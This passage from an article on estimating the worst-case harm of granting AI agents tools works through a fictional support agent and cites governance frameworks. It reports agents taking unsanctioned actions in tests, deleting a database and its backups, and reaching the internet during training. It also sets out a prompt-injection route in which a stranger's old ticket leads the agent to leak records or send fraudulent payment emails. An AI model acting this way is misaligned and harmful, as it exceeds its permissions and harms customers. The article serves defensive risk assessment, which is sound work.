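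These six failures are known because someone published them, so they are a poor sample and can't show that estimates are usually too low. Accurate estimates attract little attention, and so do estimates that are too high, because the company may withhold a harmless tool.

Half of the cases also come from tests in which developers turned off safeguards and asked agents to attack something. Such tests show what agents can do with their access, but they are weak evidence of how often an agent that answers customers' emails would behave this way. UK AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

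The rate is uncertain even within the test. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. But some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent and the uncertainty is greater.

Many incidents seem to receive little publicity. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo reports that an AI agent asked to analyse a connection error deleted the database and a disk containing about 400 megabytes of backups. Nobody appears to have verified this account, though it closely resembles the PocketOS case. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

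Anthropic followed its first search with a much wider one. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring about Anthropic's past tests, although it depends on the automated search detecting such incidents.

The cases are more useful as lower bounds on the harm an agent could do. One deletion through a domain token proves that such a deletion is possible, however rare. The actual losses were also smaller than the worst that could have happened, because both deleted databases were recovered and the maintainer rejected the malicious code.

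The missed steps differ in how much work they would have taken. Checking a token's permissions or testing a connection takes minutes, so any company can reasonably do both for every agent. Assuming that every shared service has an undiscovered flaw is more demanding, because almost any system then looks reachable and the assessor has to add barriers or accept a higher estimate. OpenAI's agents were unusually skilled at finding flaws, so a company with a less capable agent might think the assumption excessive, but it would need to reconsider when it changed the model.

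Better records would help separate common failures from rare ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or reviewing the work. To estimate how often agents fail, companies would also need to count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

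## Writing the estimate down and keeping it current

Whoever approves send_email, or investigates a leak a year later, needs to see the assumptions behind the figure of 40,000 records and the evidence for each one. They can then challenge a particular assumption instead of having to accept or reject the whole estimate.

### The support agent's estimate

OpenAI advises companies to record each agent's owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. A worst-case estimate adds the paths to harm that the assessor found, the size of the harm, and the limits that keep that harm from being larger. It should also give both the most harm anyone has achieved in tests and the most that the limits allow.

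The example below is for the narrowed version of the support agent's tools, which restricts lookups and replies to the ticket's author and sets a shared quota of 50 lookups an hour. The company and the test results are fictional.

| Entry | Support agent with send_email |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider who writes tickets and fully controls the agent |
| Time available | 16 hours, from one log review to the next |
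| Tools | read_ticket, lookup_customer, save_draft, send_email |
| Path found | Ticket to agent, agent to customer record, record to email |
| Worst case as first proposed | 40,000 other customers' records |
| Worst case as narrowed | 0 records, or 800 if the server's session code fails |
| Most obtained in tests | 0 through the tools, 800 by using the database credential directly |
| Harm outside the count | The attacker sees staff notes in his own record, or gets an email promising him a refund |
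| Chance of undoing a leak | None |
| Safeguards left out | The model's refusals and its instructions |
| Decision | Grant in the narrower form |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Accepted by | Managing director, after the privacy officer's review |
| Expires | In six months, or when anything above changes |

A separate table lists the limits, because each needs its own evidence and a figure for what happens without it.

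| Limit | Evidence | Other people's records at risk if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Login identifies the customer | Testers failed to log in as someone else | None, unless the intruder can also change the registered address; then up to 800 |
| Server returns only the author's record | Two developers read the code; a script's requests for other records failed | 800 |
| Server chooses the recipient | Two developers read the code; a script's attempts to use other addresses failed | One for each customer tricked into pasting in an attacker's text, up to 800 |
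| Database allows 50 lookups an hour | A script obtained 800 records in 16 hours | None by itself; 40,000 if the session code also fails |
| Staff review the logs every 16 hours | Dated records of past reviews | None by itself; 9,600 after eight days if the session code also fails |

No single failure in this table exposes more than 800 records between reviews. The session code and the rule about recipients run on the same server, so one flaw could remove both, but the database's quota would still apply.

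The evidence is stronger for the figure of 800 records than for the figure of zero. The script reached 800 records, so the upper and lower bounds are both 800. The zero depends on two developers having read the session code correctly, and a failed attack adds little evidence for it. If the company can fund one more check, it should pay an outsider to examine the session code.

### Refuse, grant, narrow or try

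Refusing a tool makes sense when the harm is serious and no enforced limit can reduce it enough, but it doesn't remove the risks the agent already poses. If the company refuses send_email and changes nothing else, a stranger can still obtain 40,000 records whenever the reviewer approves every draft, so narrowing lookup_customer is worth doing even if the agent never sends an email.

A company can grant an agent a tool as proposed if the company could bear the worst case and reverse it. Dayos, which automates office work, sorts requests to its IT agent partly on this basis, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Dayos scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

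| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault, and act after an engineer approves |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes | Nothing |

Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, which seems optimistic. Staff can reset the password again, but an attacker who obtained it could have read the account in the meantime. The user's confirmation doesn't prevent this if the user is the attacker.

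A narrower grant of permissions works best when it sets the worst case directly. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the maximum amount it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. If the hardware works as described, the company knows the largest possible payment before the run starts.

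A trial lowers the worst case only if it restricts what the agent can reach. A one-week trial of the original send_email would still put all 40,000 records at risk. If the company loaded only the records of 500 volunteers into the trial system, the worst case would be 500 records.

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, ran a trial of this restricted kind with coding agents in October 2025. At first it gave the agents only to its own employees, kept them away from critical systems, and blocked all MCP servers. It is now extending them to other agencies, then to contractors, and gradually adding approved MCP servers, and each extension needs a new estimate.

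### Accepting harm on other people's behalf

IMDA leaves it to the organisation deploying an agent to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. But if the support agent leaks its records, most of the harm falls on customers, who had no part in that decision. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations stay legally accountable for what their agents do, even though the framework is voluntary.

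The practical argument for letting the company decide is that customers can't inspect the session code, and asking 40,000 people about every change would be unworkable. But legal accountability comes after the harm, and it can't make a stranger forget what he has read. The company also gains from faster support while its customers carry most of the risk, so it has an incentive to judge the risk tolerable.

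At a minimum, the team that wants the tool shouldn't be the one to accept the risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates these roles for its most capable models. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This provides some independence but gives the people who might be harmed no say.

The invented company could tell customers that an agent reads their tickets and let them choose a human instead. Their agreement would mean little if the human took a week to reply, and it wouldn't cover people they mention in their tickets. Where an easy change to the tool would remove most of the harm, as it would here, the company should make it rather than ask outsiders to accept the risk.

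### What makes an estimate out of date

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an organisation that checked its procurement agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent. Over time, other agents came to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then took over a minor tool in its workflow and could change contracts and approve payments.

For the support agent, these events would make the estimate invalid:

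| Event | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| A new tool | It may open new paths, so the assessor has to trace the whole set again |
| A changed tool | If an update let the model choose the recipient, a tricked customer's record could go to an attacker |
| A wider credential | If the database account could also delete records, a server flaw could destroy data as well as leak it |
| A stronger model | The counts stay the same, but the session code needs testing against the new model |
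| A new data source | Adding payment details to the records would make each leaked record more harmful |
| More copies | No effect under a shared quota; with separate quotas, four copies could leak 3,200 records if the session code failed |
| Slower log reviews | The figure of 800 rises by 50 for each extra hour |

IMDA suggests a light review for small changes to an agent's prompt and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. This suits a worst-case estimate because the estimate doesn't rely on the prompt as a safeguard.

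The company also has to notice these events. OpenAI advises blocking any new action an update adds to a tool until the tool's owner has reviewed it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the list of approved agents with those actually running, which would reveal extra copies. Neither check would catch a remote tool whose behavior changes while its description stays the same, so the estimate needs an expiry date even if nothing seems to have changed.

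### One more tool

Suppose the support team later asks for find_similar_tickets, which shows the agent old tickets similar to the new one. The tool is read-only and uses data the company already holds, so it sounds harmless.

| Outcome | Before | With find_similar_tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers whose details a stranger can obtain | 0 | Everyone who has written in, up to 40,000 |
| People a stranger can make the agent email | Himself | Any customer whose ticket resembles his |

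The details leak because old tickets contain whatever customers wrote in them. A stranger can tell the agent to search for other people's tickets and include them in its reply. The quota doesn't prevent this because it covers the customer database, not the ticket store.

The second row changes because the stranger's ticket becomes an old ticket too. When another customer reports a similar problem, the agent reads the stranger's text and may follow the instructions in it. The customer could then receive an email from the company's real account asking her to pay a bill into the stranger's bank account.

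The company could instead let the agent search a set of solutions written by staff. Both figures would return to their earlier values, as long as staff kept customers' details and text out of the solutions.

### What official bodies and developers ask for

None of the official bodies discussed here requires a worst-case estimate. The January 2026 notice from NIST and its centre CAISI is a request for information on agent security and imposes no duties. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists risks, which can help an assessor notice a kind of failure but not work out how large it could be.

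Singapore's IMDA framework goes further, asking organisations to weigh impact and likelihood using factors such as access to sensitive data, access to external systems and reversibility. It also recommends tracing how untrusted data moves through a system, and recommends enforced limits over instructions in a prompt. However, both versions of send_email would look much the same on those three factors, because both let the agent read personal data and send messages that nobody can recall. Someone has to count the records to see the difference between 40,000 and none.

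The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad access. Read strictly, this advice would rule out the support agent even without send_email, because the agent handles personal records. They also want organisations to name who owns the risk.

OpenAI comes closest to asking for a worst-case estimate. In its guide, it advises customers to assess each agent's effective blast radius and the effects the agent can complete without another decision. It also advises them to document credible failures and abuses before giving an agent more reach, but it doesn't ask them to put a number on the harm.

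OpenAI has set a firmer limit for its own training runs. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that, after a series of incidents, the company will no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training. According to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. At its original speed, the support agent could make only 35 more lookups in that time, so most of the harm would come from the hours before anyone gave the order.

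OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about a system's risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A developer could include a worst-case estimate in a safety case, but could also argue only that harm is improbable.

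| Source | Status | Closest request to a worst-case estimate |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISI | Request for information | None |
| OWASP's agentic top 10 | Voluntary | A list of risks to check |
| IMDA | Voluntary | Weigh impact and likelihood, then judge the remaining risk |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Recommendations | Classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility |
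| OpenAI's enterprise guide | Advice to customers | Assess blast radius and completed effects |
| OpenAI's training rules | Internal policy | Document the risk before a run continues |

A regulator that required a figure might not get a useful one, because a company could report zero by assuming that its safeguards work. The regulator would also need to demand evidence for each limit and an estimate of the harm if that limit failed. A ban on internet access is easier to check, because someone can try to connect, although this test would not reveal an indirect route.
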